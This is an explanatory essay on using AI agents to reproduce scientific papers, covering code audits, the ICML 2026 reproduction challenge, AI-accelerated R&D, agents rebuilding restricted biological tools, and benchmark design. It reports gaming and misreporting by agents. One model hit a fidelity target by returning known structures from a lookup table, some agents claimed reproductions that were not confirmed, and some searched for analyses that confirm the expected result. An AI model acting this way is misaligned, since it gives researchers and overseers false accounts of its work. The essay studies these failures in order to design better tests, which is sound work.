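Besides finding problems, the workflow sped up a calculation more than tenfold in 496 articles, with similar or greater accuracy. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which doesn't endorse the results. The work is ongoing, so the figures may change.

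People can only use lists this long if most of the entries are right. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues checked this for machine learning in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their agent tried to compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code, and reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve. Most were incomplete code or mismatches between what the paper describes and what the code does. Eleven researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged two incorrect and another ten, at worst, incorrect or trivial. This false-alarm rate is low, but it doesn't show how many real problems the agent missed.

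### 2,226 papers in 19 days

In July 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce claims from papers accepted at that year's ICML conference. Participants published logbooks of their experiments, simplifications and failures, and an automated judge checked the logbooks (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026).

The challenge drew 1,221 participants, who produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, according to a summary of Abid's post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23% of the papers.

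Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. The organizers' system extracted 35,908 claims. If agents tested them all and wrongly refuted even 1% of the true ones, they could label more than 300 true claims false. Salunkhe and colleagues report that the organizers rechecked every claimed falsification and told the judge not to rely on the agents' own verdicts. These precautions are sensible, but they mean people still had to do some of the checking.

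Money also limited what participants could test. The first 750 who joined and applied could get $20 of GPU credit, which buys ten H100-hours at the rate Salunkhe and colleagues use for their own costs. Full reproductions can cost far more. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports on a separate project by SAI, a group that a University of Chicago professor co-founded. It puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of the conference's Oral papers at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. SAI completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in only eight of them. Broken code and missing files caused many of the failures, so the other 97 papers aren't necessarily false.

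### A narrow job worth automating

In 2024, the company Sakana AI released an "AI Scientist", which it presented as a system for fully automatic discovery. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, published soon afterwards by the Princeton group behind CORE-Bench, argues that such systems led to flawed science, and that AI would help more with well-scoped jobs such as rerunning a paper's code. Experts spend millions of hours a year on this, so automating it would be valuable even if programmers needed a year to adapt an agent to it.

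Agents have since become much better at original work, so the contrast is now less sharp. But the practical argument has held up well. In the group's later experiment, people reproduced results about twice as fast with an agent, and that benefit doesn't depend on whether agents ever become good scientists.

The benefit depends on what happens after an agent finds an error. If a journal has nobody to examine 50 reports about its articles, the errors will stay in print, and authors may also have to answer false accusations. Checking papers before publication avoids some of these problems, because authors can fix a mistake without a public dispute.

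### Faster AI development

Agents that get better at reproducing machine-learning papers also speed up AI development. Starace and colleagues named this as a risk when they released PaperBench. Salunkhe and colleagues note that reproduction comes up in discussions of self-improving AI systems, as a skill such a system would need before it could do original research. They also cite company reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly let agents run experiments but decide for themselves which results to trust.

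METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure how much AI is already speeding up one company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

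METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI would be about 1.2, assuming the contributions simply add.

These numbers are very uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier research. METR also had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted information that could help other developers. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of what METR saw.

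So there is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but none that reproduction benchmarks caused it.

The best reply to the worry about acceleration is that nobody can manage a risk without measuring it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why outside measurement matters. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Without access to internal data, METR would have had much less basis for questioning Anthropic's judgement.

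This reply justifies testing models, but not publishing everything a test contains. A private set of papers can provide warning that agents are getting better at research. A public collection of thousands of papers with automatic graders can do that too, but developers can also train on it, as Inherent did with 242 tasks to make Faraday.

### Rebuilding restricted biological tools

Making agents better at reproducing research could also weaken a common safeguard in biology. Some developers of biological AI tools, which can design proteins or other molecules, publish only part of their methods, perhaps to protect a product or to keep a tool with legitimate uses away from people who would misuse it. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that this safeguard may fail if an agent can rebuild the tool from public information.

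With the biosecurity organization SecureBio, the institute built a test of this. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, gave four models the task of rebuilding selected functions of three tools, two with public code and one without. The agents received training data and either the paper's abstract or its full text. They had 12 hours on one GPU and no internet access. The test measures

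fidelity = 100% × score of the agent's tool / score of the original tool

Each score covers one main function of the tool, on data or requests that the agent hadn't seen.

On the least complex tool, all four models averaged between 99% and 102% of the original score. When given the full paper, they averaged between 77% and 110% on the middle tool. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One model scored close to 100% on it, but only by returning known structures from a lookup table instead of building the tool.

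Withholding details may protect less than developers hope. Having the full paper instead of the abstract raised each model's average by 5 to 9 percentage points on the middle tool and made no clear difference on the simplest one. But the middle tool's code is public, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found moderate evidence that agents remembered some of it. Withholding details could therefore work better for a new tool that no model has seen.

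A high fidelity score also doesn't mean that the agent built an equally good tool. The agents knew which measure they would be scored on and could optimize for it, while the original developers had other goals too. The agents were given the training data, so the results don't show how well they would do if a developer withheld that as well.

Here too, a developer could run such a test before publication and use the result to decide how much detail to release. The agents' own safeguards add some protection, since Claude Fable 5 refused the task. But the four models in the study attempted it, including two that anyone can download, so refusals by one company's model aren't enough.

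### What the mathematicians object to

On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration objecting to how AI companies treat mathematics. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they object that the companies' goals and those of mathematicians are "severely misaligned".

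The declaration describes the main goal of mathematics as "conceptual understanding and insight" (quoted in Pachter, *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, 2026). It criticizes companies for rushing to announce solutions without taking the time to write them up properly, identify the new ideas or cite earlier work. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026) that the declaration also objects to companies using mathematical problems as benchmarks, and describes this as part of a wider problem that affects other sciences and creative professions.

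Reproduction benchmarks could distort science in a similar way. They reward an agent for recovering a published number, while a scientist usually wants to know whether the claim is true and why. If journals relied on automated checks, researchers might also favour small experiments with one clear result over important work that is hard to check.

Several mathematicians and scientists have replied to the declaration. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But he argues that universities have long rewarded people for producing papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at it. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested,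 and that machine-made proofs could make them think harder about what is worth understanding. Pachter agrees with the declaration about the companies but thinks the mathematical community has also neglected its students and ideas.

Doğan's argument is a good defence of reproduction benchmarks. If academic careers reward new papers more than checks of old ones, a benchmark that rewards checking could offset that bias. But it has to reward an agent for showing that a result is wrong as well as for matching it. The ICML challenge did this to a small extent. Hugging Face (2026) promised top finishers $4,000 in GPU credits, including $500 for the best falsification or negative result.

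A stronger objection is that students may learn less if agents reproduce papers for them. Reproducing an experiment is a good way to learn how it works, and a student who only reads an agent's report may miss the decisions that made it succeed. Supervisors could still ask students to reproduce a few papers themselves and leave the rest to agents, but the students would be doing work that an agent could finish sooner.

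### Private papers and yearly editions

Keeping a benchmark's tasks private can make them harder to memorize or train on. 量子位 reports that UniPat AI has published 12 of the 93 tasks in *PaperBenchX*, one from each research area, and keeps the other 81 private.

Keeping tasks private prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Carlini, who hadn't built CORE-Bench, noticed that its grader was rejecting correct answers, which would have been much harder if he had seen only the scores. The tasks also aren't fully private when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the benchmark maker has to send them there. The maker would need the developer to agree not to keep them or train on them.

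RECLAIM is designed to use new papers every year, which solves part of the problem without secrecy, but people have to check the shortlisted papers by hand for every edition.

Yearly editions also make it harder to measure progress. Suppose an agent succeeds on about 30% of papers. With 100 papers in each edition, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two editions is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 100) = 12.7 percentage points

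A score could rise by ten points just because the new edition's papers happened to be easier. Testing an older agent on the new edition would help, because both agents would then face the same papers. In RECLAIM, the GPU time for one agent's 100 attempts cost about $940 on average, plus model fees. That is affordable, but the test is only possible if the older model is still available.

### Scoring honesty and reliability

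An agent that fails and admits it is more useful than one that fails and reports success, but a plain success rate treats them the same. A benchmark could give 1 point for a correct claim of success, 0 for making no claim, and −c for a false one. An agent whose chance of being right is p then gains from making the claim only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, it should claim success only when it is more than 75% sure.

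Even a mild penalty would have changed RECLAIM's results a great deal. With c = 1, MiniMax would score at most −23, because it claimed 43 reproductions and had 10 confirmed attempts. DeepSeek, the most successful agent, would score at most 19, because it claimed only 19 reproductions.

A large penalty for false claims can teach an agent to claim nothing. This is a real risk because the agents that Nadgir and colleagues tested on CORE-Bench could not tell which of their answers were right. Grading errors would also be more harmful, since a judge that wrongly rejects a success would count an honest agent as dishonest.

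Benchmark makers have to repeat the test to measure reliability. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each attempt has only a 22% chance of succeeding on all three of three independent attempts. Someone who plans to run the agent once would want to know how reliable it is, but making three attempts per paper triples the cost.

The wording of the instructions should also vary. Alizadeh et al. found that subtle changes in wording could lead agents to search for an analysis that confirms the expected result. Giving agents the original paper modestly improved their performance but biased them on tasks where reproduction was impossible. A good test of honesty would therefore include some impossible tasks. These take a lot of work to make because someone has to establish that the result can't be reproduced and that the failure isn't just due to a lack of skill.

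### Choosing papers that matter

Most benchmark makers choose papers that are affordable to run and easy to grade, but they could prioritize results that many people rely on or that look doubtful. In economics, for example, they could start with articles whose main estimate changes sharply when one unit is removed from the data. Agents would then do useful checking while taking the test.

Doubtful papers may need more computing than a benchmark can provide, and they have no reliable answer key. Experts can settle the answer first, as they did for PRBench, but then the agent's attempt adds little to what people know about the paper. One solution is to score agents on papers with known answers and have them attempt a separate set of unsettled ones, which people check afterwards. The second set wouldn't produce a score to report at a model's launch, so it would have to be paid for by someone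 who wanted the answers.

### Limiting what comes out

A benchmark maker can also publish scores but share the tasks, graders or logs only with a small group of vetted researchers. This makes it harder to use the benchmark for training, and in biology it avoids giving people a guide to rebuilding a restricted tool.

A drawback of restricting access is that readers have to trust the people who have it. For example, readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic can see its conclusions but not most of the evidence that METR considered most important. Restrictions can also favour the largest companies, which can afford to build their own tasks, over university researchers, who often can't.

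For biological tools with a serious potential for misuse, limited release seems justified despite that drawback, since the public needs to know roughly what agents can do but hardly anyone needs the working details. The case for limited release is weaker for ordinary machine-learning papers. Anyone can already read the papers and PaperBench's grading method, so a new benchmark that hid its tasks would slow developers only a little. The strongest reason to restrict release in machine learning is to withhold large, ready-made collections of training tasks, which save a developer much more work than a 20-paper test does.
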